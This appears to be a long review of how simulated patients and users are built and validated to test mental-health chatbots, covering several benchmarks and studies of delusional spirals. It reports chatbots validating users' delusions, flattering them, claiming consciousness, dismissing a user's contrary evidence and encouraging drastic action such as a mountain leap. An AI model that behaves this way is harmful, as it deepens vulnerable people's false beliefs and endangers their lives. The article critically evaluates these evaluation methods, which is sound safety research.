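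Disclosure therefore depends partly on what the chatbot does, which improves on a profile that only specifies "low disclosure". But the model playing Victoria receives the whole network, with a note identifying the hidden links, so it still has to follow an instruction to hold back. In VERA-MH, clinicians could see little effect of the disclosure instruction. Hidden links are also best suited to things a person hasn't recognised, so they fit less well for the woman with the landlord, who knows what she thinks about at night and chooses not to mention it.

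### The reconstruction reward

Victoria could give many believable answers to the same question, so the team couldn't train the simulator by comparing its messages with correct ones. They trained two models instead. The Observer draws a network from a profile or a conversation, and the Actor plays the patient. The Actor holds five conversations based on the same network. The Observer then reads each transcript and tries to redraw the network from what the patient said. The score is

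$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the redrawn arrows that are correct and $R$ is the share of the original arrows that the Observer recovered. An arrow pointing the wrong way counts as an error.

Victoria's network has four arrows. If the Observer draws three arrows after one conversation and all are correct, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.75 and the score is 0.86. If it draws three after another conversation and only one is correct, the score is 0.29. Training makes the Actor favour conversations like the highest-scoring of the five over those like the lowest-scoring.

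This reward measures whether the Actor expresses the network it received, but not whether that network is true of any patient, as the team acknowledges. The Observer learned from networks that GPT-5 had written from the case reports, rather than directly from the reports. The Actor first trained on 423 simulated conversations, and no real patient's conversation was used in the training.

The reward may also favour openness. If a patient keeps her fear to herself, the Observer has nothing to redraw, so a believable but guarded conversation could score badly.

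### How SimAI performed

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each described a patient with a condition they knew. They then interviewed four simulators playing that patient, for about 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Besides scoring high for authenticity, *SimAI* had the highest ratings for resembling typical help-seeking (4.47 out of 5) and for readiness for use in training (4.40). One participant praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure", when it played a severely depressed patient.

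It scored lower than the best rival on staying consistent with its role (3.87 against 4.47) and on challenging the counsellor (3.63 against 3.90). The second shortfall matters more for safety testing, because a patient who is easy for a counsellor is probably easy for a chatbot too. Only four of the 30 participants described a patient with suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Conversations generated from the same profile also varied more than those from the rival simulators. The team counts this as a strength, but without a comparison to real patients, nobody can tell whether the conversations vary too little, too much or in the wrong ways.

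The team also used 42 simulated users to test how chatbots respond to delusional thinking late in a long conversation, with the earlier turns supplied in advance. GPT-4o behaved most dangerously, Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, and Gemini 3 Pro fell in between. In one exchange, the user describes an old self as a chrysalis that has to dissolve, and the chatbot answers, "So take that step." The failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such users. The team has not yet tested whether the results match expert role-play more generally. As *PRISM-X* showed for preferences, a simulation can rank chatbots correctly and still portray individuals poorly.

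The Actor's instructions also prevent tests of how a chatbot responds to someone who has decided how and when to die. If a simulated patient is suicidal, the thoughts must stay passive and vague, with no intent, plan or method. Other teams try to prevent this softening, but here the instructions require it.

### Measuring the distance from real conversations

*K-Bench* is a September 2026 test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations. The team developed the profiles for its simulated users from accounts by people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. To check realism, the team used 50 voice conversations between other people and a mental health chatbot named Amanda.

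Software split everything the real and simulated users said into chunks of about 20 words and converted each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar lists. The team then used these lists to calculate three measures of how far apart the sets of conversations were. Lower scores mean a closer match.

| Measure | What it compares | Range for four simulators |
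|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | How far a chunk is from the most similar chunk in the other cloud | 0.404 to 0.486 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity between the clouds with similarity inside each | 0.017 to 0.024 |
| Fréchet distance | The centres of the clouds and how they spread | 0.056 to 0.076 |

The measures detect different faults. A simulator that only repeated one realistic sentence would have a low nearest-neighbour distance, because that sentence closely matches a real one. The other two measures would detect the repetition, because all the simulator's sentences would fall on a single point.

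The team concludes that the overlap is substantial, but the figures can't support this without a baseline for how much real people differ from one another. Splitting the 50 real conversations into two halves and measuring the distance between them would provide one. If the halves were 0.40 apart on the first measure, the simulated users would be about as close to real people as real people are to each other, whereas a distance of 0.25 would show a clear gap. *K-Bench* reports no such figure, though Zhou and colleagues did compare their groups of human customers with one another. Outsiders can't calculate it because the team keeps its transcripts private to stop developers from tuning chatbots to the test.

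Cutting the text into equal chunks also hides some of the best-documented faults of simulated users. It removes differences in message length, such as that between a user who types six words and one who types three paragraphs. The measures also don't account for order, so a user who confesses in the first message could get the same score as one who confesses in the twentieth.

The biggest limitation is that the records of the 50 real people contain no crises, because the studies that recorded them didn't let anyone who showed signs of risk continue. The team therefore reports comparing them with simulated users who were not at risk. But 160 of the test's 200 profiles involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The comparison doesn't measure how realistic those 160 are, and a model that sounds like a mildly anxious person may still play a suicidal one badly.

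It is also unclear how many simulated conversations the team compared. The methods describe 50 for each model, of which only ten were free of risk. If the team compared all 50, the small distances would suggest that the measures barely distinguish a crisis from an ordinary chat.

### Pace, mood and variety

*PSI-Bench* measures features that a developer can recognise and try to fix. The team compared simulated depressed patients with the people in 1,398 human conversations. They ran two existing patient simulators on seven language models each, with a model playing the therapist. The human conversations are 475 counselling transcripts and 923 chats between paid online workers, all of which the team describes as acted or crowdsourced. None are from depressed patients in treatment, because the team could not use real clinical records for privacy reasons.

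| | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Messages with a verbal sign of depression | 34% | 50% to 93% |
| Signs of depression per 1,000 words or word pieces | 24 | 6 to 22 |
| Spread in variety of vocabulary (standard deviation) | 23.8 | 6.9 to 9.8 |

The signs of depression include absolute words such as "always" and "never", gloomy words, and hesitations. People concentrated these signs in a few short messages. The simulators put at least one in most messages, but with far more text around it.

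The last row shows that simulated patients resembled one another in vocabulary much more than people did. Part of this difference may arise because people wrote much less and the measure is less stable for short texts.

The difference in pace matters most for long safety tests. A language model sorted the patients' messages by whether the patient was stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing change. More than 40% of real people were still stuck at every one of the first 16 turns, whereas most simulated patients had moved on by about the third. The simulated patients' mood also started out negative and turned positive from about the fourth turn, while 30% to 50% of real people's messages at any point were emotionally neutral.

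The profiles came from the same conversations that served as the standard, which gave the simulators an advantage in matching the content. They still moved too fast, which makes the evidence of failure more convincing. A more serious complication is that the people in the original conversations talked to other people, while the simulated patients talked to a language model therapist that may have pushed them towards solutions. The team got consistent results with a different model as therapist, but both models could share that tendency.

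*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found a similar difference. Explaining and clarifying the problem made up 59% of what human role-players did, compared with 45% for simulated clients. Simulated clients spent more of the conversation on help and problem-solving (18%, compared with 11%) because they more readily revealed the problems described in their instructions.

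If a simulated user recovers by the fourth turn of a 20-turn test, the chatbot faces distress for only a few turns and gratitude for the rest. The test will then miss any worsening after the tenth turn in how the chatbot replies to a person in despair.

The agreement between *PSI-Bench* and mental health professionals supports the findings on pace less strongly than those on style. The 20 professionals chose the more realistic of two simulated conversations, and their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time. But the team only paired simulators at least four places apart in the ranking, and the professionals saw just the first three patient messages. Even so, some commented that the less realistic patients proposed solutions too soon.

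### Coherent patients, false population

Health surveys are better than records of conversations for checking a whole population of simulated patients. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, compared simulated people with NHANES, a health survey of a representative sample of Americans. Four inexpensive models filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each combination was written both as a clinician's notes and as a self-description. Each model answered 30 times per version, giving 28,800 sets of answers in total. The study did not include conversations.

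Each simulated person's answers generally made sense together. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated people with a score of 10 or more reported at least one of these clearly enough to meet this requirement. If the models had answered each item independently of the others, about 90% would have done so.

The population was wrong. The table leaves out the simulated transgender people, because the survey doesn't identify transgender respondents.

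| PHQ-8 score | US adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10 or more | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| 20 or more (also in the row above) | 0.6% | 0% |

Most adults have few symptoms and a few have very many, but the models produced moderately unhappy people, any one of whom could pass for real. None of the 14,400 simulated people had a score of 20 or more, whereas about 86 would have at the survey's rate.

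The simulation also changed the differences between groups. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than white adults on average. In the simulation, they scored 0.13 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer who used these simulated people to look for racial disparities could conclude that there were none.

Some of the simulated patients' excess depression comes from comparing them with survey respondents. The survey's interviewers asked the questions in person, which may discourage people from admitting to symptoms, and the models may have imagined patients at a clinic. Keough estimates that roughly half the excess remains when the simulated patients are compared with primary-care patients instead.

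The finding that no simulated person was severely depressed calls for more caution. Asking a model 30 times about the same short description shows its usual answer, not the range of people who fit the description. Keough therefore draws no conclusions about whether the models match the variance of real scores. A request for 100 different people might have produced some severe cases. Repeating the same description doesn't explain the high scores, though, because the instructions asked for statistically likely answers, and the median simulated adult scored 7, compared with 2 for the median American adult.

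VERA-MH avoids this problem in part because clinicians set its proportions of high, medium and low risk by hand. A developer who asks a model to invent 1,000 typical users has no such protection. A chatbot that failed only people with the most severe depression would have a perfect record with this simulated population. Reweighting can't fix that, because the population includes no one with depression that severe.

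### Whose records exist

The rules that protect patients are reasonable, but they tend to exclude records of the patients in most danger. This leaves researchers with the least evidence about the people whom a crisis test simulates. These rules are why *K-Bench* had no real crises and *PSI-Bench* had no real patients. For *PsychePass*, experts checked the final profiles for anonymity and harmlessness.

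Selecting profiles for quality can make simulated clients even less representative of real users. *PsychePass* sorted more than 10,000 candidate profiles by complexity of language, emotional intensity and relevance to counselling, then chose 100. If the 100 were high scorers, the simulated clients will be more eloquent and more upset than the platform's users, and someone who types "idk just tired" would have had little chance of selection.

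Case reports are even less typical. Clinicians usually publish a case because it is rare, difficult or instructive. They also write it after they have worked out the causes, which helps in building a causal network but makes the patient seem easier to understand than at the first meeting. People who leave after one session seldom become case reports, and people who have told nobody, like the woman with the landlord, never do.

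Making more profiles from each report doesn't correct a slant in the reports. GPT-5 turned the 516 cases behind *SimAI* into 3,096 profiles, and combining each profile with six patterns of hidden links produced 18,576 training examples. Each patient is the source of 36 examples, so anything peculiar to one patient can appear 36 times. Researchers also build simulators from people's Reddit histories and collect chat logs from users who became delusional. This online material has its own slant because people are more likely to share a conversation that went dramatically wrong than one that petered out.

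Unusual cases are also the hardest to make anonymous, because a rare combination of illness, job and accident can identify someone even when their name is removed. The *SimAI* team is waiting for the publisher's permission before it releases its profiles and networks, but that permission wouldn't mean that the patients agree. Someone who agreed to a report for other doctors may not have expected a language model to play a character based on them, or a company to use that character to test a product.

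Strange and severe cases can be an advantage in a stress test. *K-Bench* deliberately goes further than its source material by combining risks in equal proportions. Of its 200 simulated users, 36 face all four of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and 89 are in imminent danger. Testers can adjust for these proportions because the team chose them. With case reports and shared logs, nobody knows how much more likely unusual people were to be included, so a failure rate measured on those cases can't be converted into one for ordinary users.

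## Experiments with simulated users prone to delusion

Most of what researchers know about chatbots and delusions comes from cases dramatic enough to reach a newspaper, a court or a medical journal. Aquilina and colleagues collected 40 such sources for *Lost in Delusion*. One describes a woman who quit her job and left home, convinced that she was God and that ChatGPT was an AI version of herself. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs.

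A case report can't show how much the chatbot contributed to a person's delusion, because the person might have become delusional anyway. A simulation could, because the experimenter can run the same simulated user again with a different chatbot. But the experimenter also writes the simulated user's instructions. If the instructions tell the user to become more convinced with every message, conviction will rise whatever the chatbot writes, so the rise won't be evidence that the chatbot caused it.

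A tester could check for this circularity by having the same simulated user talk to one chatbot that agrees with the delusion, one that stays neutral and one that disagrees. The invented figures below show the user's conviction at the end of each conversation, on a scale of 1 to 10, after starting at 4.

| Simulated user | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot stays neutral | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
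| Follows a script | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Follows the chatbot | 9 | 4 | 2 |

A tester who tried only the agreeable chatbot couldn't tell these two users apart. The second user may not be realistic either. Psychiatrists question delusions cautiously because a patient may become defensive, so a real person might end at 9, 7 and 8.

### Fixed scripts

In the simplest tests, the simulated user can't react to the chatbot's replies. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) put eight chatbots through 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, 1,536 turns in total. Each scenario follows a developing delusion, such as a belief in a divine mission or in hidden personal messages. A judge scored whether the chatbot confirmed the delusion, enabled harm or suggested help. All eight chatbots tended to go along with the delusions rather than challenge them.

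Aquilina and colleagues classify this test as a short scripted exchange. In a script, the delusion advances as written even if the chatbot objects every time, so the simulated user's growing conviction isn't a finding.

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues also fixed the chatbot's earlier replies. They gave each model the history of a single simulated conversation and coded 200 items by hand, according to *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The comparison is fair because every model starts from the same text, but the results depend on one simulated user.

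Scripts can show how a chatbot treats someone who has already reached a certain stage of delusion, but not whether the chatbot would have led them to that stage. They are still useful because some people bring the chatbot a delusion that formed elsewhere.

### Role-play with a set character

In *Spiral-Bench*, a test that Samuel Paech published in 2025, the model Kimi-K2 plays a highly suggestible "seeker" who reacts to the chatbot's replies. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, Kimi-K2 holds 30 conversations of 20 turns with each chatbot, and may pursue conspiracy theories or brainstorm wild ideas. A judge then records the chatbot's protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and its risky behaviour, such as flattery or claiming to be conscious.

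The 2025 results are now of historical interest. The Decoder reported scores of over 86 for GPT-5 and o3, and 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

A suggestible user probably exaggerates the differences between chatbots. If a chatbot praises a strange idea at turn three, the user is likely to return with a stranger one, which gives the chatbot more opportunity to go wrong. A chatbot that pushes back early may face a calmer user for the rest of the test. The final scores therefore depend on both the chatbot's tendencies and how suggestible the tester made the user. The ranking can still be right, but a gap of 60 points could be much smaller with a user who was harder to sway.

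Tim Hua tested eleven chatbots in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), a ten-day project. Grok-4 played nine characters, sent 12 messages in each conversation and graded the replies. Three of the characters believed they had made a discovery in mathematics or science, three were preoccupied with the idea that the world is a simulation, and three had other delusions. Hua chose the nine characters partly because they drew out bad behaviour from the chatbots. The instructions specified how Grok-4 should act at each turn and had the character's mental health deteriorate over the conversation.

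The user's decline is therefore scripted, even though Grok-4 writes fresh messages. This design is better for comparing chatbots than the suggestible seeker, because every chatbot faces a similar decline. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 pushed back about equally on average, but GPT-4o began to do so towards the end, when the user was taking drastic action. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes encouraged the action, including a leap from a mountain peak. These findings about how the two chatbots (both now old) responded to rising danger would hold even if no real person declined at that pace.

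A reader who commented on *AI Induced Psychosis* raised a more serious doubt, which was that the characters wrote more than three sentences at a time with perfect spelling. In the real transcripts this reader had seen, the most common reply was something like "yes" or "okay". Another reader answered that some people do write to chatbots in paragraphs. The first reader also described a common pattern in which someone brings up a vague idea out of curiosity and the chatbot declares it the key to quantum consciousness.

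If that account is typical, these tests partly reverse the roles of user and chatbot. The simulated user arrives with an elaborate delusion and takes it a step further in each message, while the chatbot only has to agree. If the user just typed "okay", the next step would be left to the chatbot, and the test would show whether it took it. The evidence for this is one person's reading of some transcripts, but the objection applies to most experiments in this field.

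### The same person with and without a delusion

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of delusion. They had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine features of their 40 cases into 30 profiles. Each profile describes a person who is attached to the chatbot as a partner, believes it is conscious, or believes they have a spiritual mission. A Qwen model then played each person twice, once with the delusion and once with the same distress but no delusion. Both versions began with the same ordinary messages.

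One profile is a 22-year-old barista who recently went through a breakup. In both versions she stops eating proper meals. In the delusional version, she says she doesn't need food because the AI fills her up emotionally.

Each conversation has 16 turns and four phases: no distress, mild distress, moderate distress, and moderate distress with thoughts of harm. Three schedules vary the pace by dividing the turns among the phases 4-4-4-4, 2-2-8-4 or 2-8-2-4. A judge scored each reply on the three measures from *The Psychogenic Machine*.

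Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and the three smaller models in 53% to 61%. These figures include replies that carried on without addressing the belief. In conversations without a delusion, the rates were all below 6%, but this comparison is of little use because there was almost nothing delusional to confirm.

Suggestions to seek outside support are a better basis for comparison, because a person thinking about harm needs them in either version. The table shows the share of final-phase replies that included such a suggestion.

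| Chatbot | Distress only | Distress with delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% |

When the team asked the weaker chatbots, OLMo and Qwen, to rate the simulated user's distress before replying, both rated it moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88% of the final turns with a delusion. But they seldom acted on the distress.

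The delusional messages were about eight words longer in the final phase and addressed the chatbot as "you" more often. But they contained at least as many words associated with suicide, and the main results held when the team adjusted for differences in wording. The simulator also conveyed delusion less clearly than distress. The clinically trained raters' agreement with the intended labels was only 0.57 for delusion.

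On the circularity test, this user mostly follows a script. Distress rises on schedule whatever the chatbot does, and the instructions for each phase make the belief firmer. The user must also "respond with excitement, fascination, or deepening conviction" when the chatbot validates the belief, and may never correct what the chatbot says about itself. Aquilina and colleagues measure the chatbot's behavior and don't present the user's decline as a finding. The fixed schedule helps because no chatbot can make its test easier by calming the user.

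Their explanation for the failures is less well supported. They suggest that each delusional premise a chatbot leaves unchallenged adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it less likely to intervene later. In delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises were associated with fewer suggestions of help (a correlation of −0.44). Without a delusion, the correlation was slightly positive (+0.26). But a chatbot that tends to accept premises may also seldom suggest help, and the simulated user is instructed to become more convinced after each acceptance. A better test would replace an accepting reply with a neutral one and let the conversation continue, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did with concerning replies in SIM-VAIL.

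The pace of the decline made no detectable difference to the chatbots' average scores in 16-turn conversations that always ended in the same four-turn crisis. This doesn't mean that a rapid crisis is no more dangerous to a person than a slow one.

### How belief can rise on both sides

None of these studies measured whether the user and the chatbot reinforce delusion in each other, but Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) did so in a small simulation in *Technological folie à deux*. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They argue that a chatbot's habit of agreeing and a person's preference for agreement could produce something similar.

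In the simulation, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some initial level of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Every conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The chatbot had one of six personalities, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The team ran 300 conversations, ten for each pairing of user and chatbot.

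They then tested whether each side's paranoia predicted the other's next message. Leaving out the other terms, the two equations are

$$U_t = \rho_U U_{t-1} + 0.374\,C_{t-1}$$

$$C_t = \rho_C C_{t-1} + 0.450\,U_{t-1}$$

where $U$ and $C$ are the paranoia of the user and the chatbot, and each $\rho$ is how much of a side's own paranoia carries over from its previous message. If the coefficients are in rating points, an extra point from the chatbot adds 0.37 to the user's next message, which adds 0.17 to the chatbot's reply.

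Influence in both directions doesn't guarantee a spiral. With no carry-over, the extra point would soon fade. For paranoia to keep growing through this loop alone, $(1-\rho_U)(1-\rho_C)$ must be smaller than 0.374 × 0.450, or about 0.17, where $\rho_U$ and $\rho_C$ are the shares the two sides carry over. If those shares are equal, each must be at least 0.59. The paper reports the two cross-effects but not the carry-over, so we can't tell from the coefficients whether the loop sustains itself.

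The simulated user responds to the chatbot. The analysis adjusts for the pairing and for how far the conversation has gone, so instructions that simply made the user steadily more paranoid, whatever the chatbot said, wouldn't produce these cross-effects.

The instructions could still have shaped that response. A model playing a paranoid person will probably treat a suspicious remark as confirmation, because paranoid characters do that. The researchers also gave some of the chatbots a paranoia-reinforcing personality, reasoning that long use might produce one. The simulation therefore shows what may happen once a chatbot reinforces paranoia, but not that an ordinary chatbot comes to do so. Using one model for both the user and the chatbot adds another difficulty, because language models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text, whichever part they play.

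Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. They see the results as evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a user's paranoia in unhelpful ways. That interpretation is reasonable, but it needs qualifying because they had instructed the model on what kind of chatbot to be.

### Users built from Reddit histories

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, based their simulated users on real people's Reddit posts. They gave GPT-5-nano five posts by one person and asked it to reply as that person in one to three sentences. They did not tell it to be paranoid, give it a delusion to act out or set a schedule for getting worse.

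The treatment group consists of 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The control group came from communities about subjects such as cooking and engineering. To make the groups more comparable, the team used each person's writing and activity to estimate how likely they were to belong to the treatment group, sorted everyone into seven bands by that likelihood, and dropped one band with too few controls. This left 18,596 control users.

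To check style, the team compared how often the simulated and real users drew on different categories of words, such as pronouns and words for emotions. The simulated users' averages correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with the person they imitated, and at 0.61 to 0.70 with a random person from the same band, so the simulator had captured some of each person's individual style. But this check measures communicative fidelity, and a spiral depends on whether the person decides to accept what the chatbot suggests. A person's five Reddit posts may contain no example of them changing their mind.

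Each simulated user then talked to GPT-5 and two small open models for what the paper calls 34 turns (the printed examples have 17 messages from each side). A classifier gave every user message a DelusionScore from 0 to 1. The score rose by about 0.02 per turn in the treatment group and fell by slightly more than 0.01 per turn in the control group.

The control group varies the user and keeps the chatbots the same, so it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the rise. Perhaps people who write about unreality drift further into the subject with any conversation partner. The model also sees the same five posts before every message, which could gradually pull the conversation back to the topics of those posts.

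Another experiment varied the chatbot by giving it the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and asking it to respond accordingly. The treatment users' scores fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. In one pair of examples, a user imagines running a café that feels more real than their own life. The ordinary chatbot calls the café's name inevitable, and the user's score rises from 0.42 to 0.90. The chatbot given the score explains that repetition can make an idea feel certain, and the user's score falls to 0.21.

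These simulated users respond to the chatbot instead of following a script, so the study does better on the circularity test than the others. But there are two reasons to doubt that it shows delusions growing.

The first is the score, which comes from a classifier trained to separate posts in the treatment communities from posts in the control communities. One of the treatment communities is about excessive daydreaming, and two are about depersonalisation, in which people feel unreal but usually know this is only a feeling. When two annotators labelled 100 posts as delusional or not, they agreed with the community label for 80. A rising score may often mean the user is writing more about unreality, without believing anything new. Shimgekar and colleagues themselves say that the score measures language rather than belief.

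The second is a check without the matching. The treatment group's rise disappeared for GPT-5 (−0.001 per turn), shrank to 0.004 for Qwen and remained at 0.014 for Llama. The team describes these results as noisier. But the matching kept all 1,166 treatment users and removed only controls, so it isn't obvious why the treatment group's trend should change so much. The gap between the groups was large with or without matching, but that gap could exist before the chatbot's first reply.

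### Interventions tested on simulated users

Aquilina and colleagues also tested whether seven alternatives to the ordinary prompt would make the four open models safer. In some, the model first assessed the user's distress or delusion, and in others it first wrote itself advice on how to reply.

Assessing distress helped only when there was no delusion. In distress-only conversations, it multiplied the odds of a reply scoring as more harmful by 0.36. With a delusion, the multiplier was 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69), so the odds barely changed. Assessing the delusion and then writing advice significantly reduced confirmation of delusions. With a second judge, assessing the delusion alone significantly reduced it, so the need for advice is less certain than the main analysis suggests. Summarising the conversation first made the model less likely to suggest help.

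The best method depends on the model recognising a delusion, and some models did this poorly. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without a delusion. Shimgekar and colleagues instead used a separate classifier, which did well on new posts from the communities that supplied its training data but might do much worse on other people's messages.

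The two studies make opposite assumptions about whether a good reply helps. The barista gets worse on a fixed schedule however well the chatbot responds, so the experiment can measure whether the replies improve but not whether they help her. The café owner gives up most of the belief within 17 messages because the chatbot gently doubts it. Judges and clinicians generally treat a delusion as a fixed belief, and a person who abandoned one so easily may not have been delusional. The fall in DelusionScore is good evidence that the chatbot's replies changed, but weak evidence that the same replies would help a patient.

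### Which conclusions need a faithful human

Some conclusions are only about how the chatbot replied to certain messages. As in any stress test, these require only that someone could have sent those messages. One example is the finding that OLMo failed to suggest help to people whose distress it recognised.

Chatbot rankings depend partly on the kind of person the tester simulates. Claude Sonnet 4 did very well in Hua's test and poorly on *Spiral-Bench*. Hua suspected that this was because the characters differed. Most of Hua's had suffered a recent blow such as a divorce or a lost job, while the seeker in *Spiral-Bench* was merely curious and eager. Having Kimi-K2 play Hua's characters didn't seem to change the result, which supports that explanation. Claude may have responded to signs of stress rather than to the delusion, which neither test alone would have revealed. A cheerful person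 with a grand theory may need as much protection as a desperate one.

Simulations can show that chatbots strengthen delusions, or that a safer prompt weakens them, only if the simulated user responds as real people do. A realistic-looking spiral isn't enough to show this, because the agreeable chatbot in the first table produced the same final conviction in both users. Researchers would have to know how real people's next messages differ after a chatbot agrees with a belief, questions it or changes the subject.

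Chat logs from people who became delusional contain such messages, and Moore and colleagues' *DelusionEval* replays some of them. But the chatbot's replies in those logs were not randomly assigned, and a chatbot may agree more because the user has already become more convinced. Even real logs therefore can't easily show whether the chatbot's agreement strengthened the user's belief or the user's belief made the chatbot agree.

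## Real delusional conversations and tests that replay them

Some people who became delusional while talking to a chatbot have given researchers their chat logs, so testers no longer have to guess how such users write. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots.

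The team recruited some participants through a survey. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, passed on other logs with their owners' consent. The team left out logs that weren't in English, hard-to-read files and logs without signs of delusion. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

One person asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

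After reading samples of the logs, the researchers listed 28 behaviours, or codes, to look for. Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and scored how well the message fitted each code, from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, or at least 9 for some codes, including those about harm. On a sample of 560 items, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Half of the sample was messages the model had already flagged. In the other half, drawn at random, the model found a behaviour 49 times and the raters only 25 times, so many of the rates below are probably too high.

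### What a faithful simulator would reproduce

| What users did | Average share of a person's messages | People who did it at least five times |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed friendship or partnership with the chatbot | 21.6% | 19 |
| Treated the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 19 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 18 |
| Expressed romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% | 15 |
| Said they felt alone | 1.6% | 16 |
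| Expressed violent thoughts | 0.1% | 2 |
| Expressed suicidal thoughts | under 0.1% | 3 |

The figure for friendship is especially doubtful, because the raters agreed with only 5 of the 12 such messages that the model flagged in the sample. Taken together with the team's summaries of each person's log, the rates suggest that a faithful simulated user would do the following:

- Write mostly about other things. People endorsed a delusion in about one message in six, while their chatbots did so in 29.4% of replies. This fits the complaint that simulated users arrive with an elaborate delusion and leave the chatbot only to agree.
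- Grow attached to the chatbot. Friendship and romance are as much a part of these logs as strange theories are.
- Begin with an ordinary purpose, such as writing a screenplay or brainstorming inventions.
- Sometimes express doubt. One person showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against its claims, and it dismissed them. Aquilina and colleagues' simulated users could never correct what the chatbot said about itself.
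- Try to keep the chatbot's personality alive. One person had the chatbot write a ritual message describing its character, then pasted it into conversation after conversation.
- Hold conversations of very different lengths. The median was 14 messages and the longest was 5,067.

Suicidal and violent messages are too rare to calibrate a simulator on. There are 69 suicidal messages, and only three people wrote five or more, so a simulator tuned to them would largely copy those few people. Moore and colleagues checked every message that the model had flagged as suicidal, but they didn't search the rest of the logs for ones it had missed. Their code for suicidal messages also requires an explicit statement, so it wouldn't cover the remark by the woman with the landlord that nothing will matter much after this month. Testers therefore can't use the logs to estimate how often people hint at suicide.

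Other behaviours are common in the logs, but the sample is too selective to show how common they are among all users. Nobody coded ordinary users' messages in the same way, so some of these behaviours may have nothing to do with delusion. The sample is also small, with 19 people compared with the almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project had documented, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). People who still believe what the chatbot told them have little reason to report harm, so the logs probably over-represent people who later doubted it.

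Even within the sample, a few people can dominate the overall figures. One person's log contains 31% of all the messages. Romantic interest appears in about 14% of all user messages but in only 5.8% of the average person's, because some heavy users expressed it very often. A tester who used the 14% figure would make the typical simulated user express romantic interest far too often.

### How user and chatbot influence each other

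Rates don't show how a user responds to the chatbot, which is what a simulator most needs to get right. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same set of messages to estimate this. Their model works in four steps:

1. Every message has a label of 1 if it endorses a delusion and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Each delusional message adds 1 to two running totals. One represents its influence on the other party and the other its influence on its own author's later messages.
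3. Each total shrinks by a fixed proportion every time the party it influences writes a message.
4. The totals, multiplied by estimated strengths, raise the odds that the next message will endorse a delusion.

For the average user, with the estimates filled in, the equation is

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = -2.98 + 1.25\,z_{CH,t} + 1.01\,z_{HH,t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the user's message $t$ endorses a delusion, $z_{CH}$ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot on the human, and $z_{HH}$ that of the human's own earlier messages. Each total follows

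$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the number of new delusional messages and $\lambda$ sets how fast their influence fades. For the chatbot's influence on the user, $\lambda$ is 0.86.

With no delusional messages so far, the probability that the user's next message is delusional is 4.8%. If the chatbot then endorses a delusion once, $z_{CH}$ becomes $e^{-0.86}$, or 0.42, and the probability rises to 7.9%. If neither party endorses a delusion again, the probability falls to 6.0% for the user's following message. The chatbot reacts more strongly to the user. Its probability rises from 7.1% to 21% after one delusional message from the user.

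| Influence | Odds of a delusional message, just after one such message | Half-life, in messages by the party influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | 0.81 |
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 |
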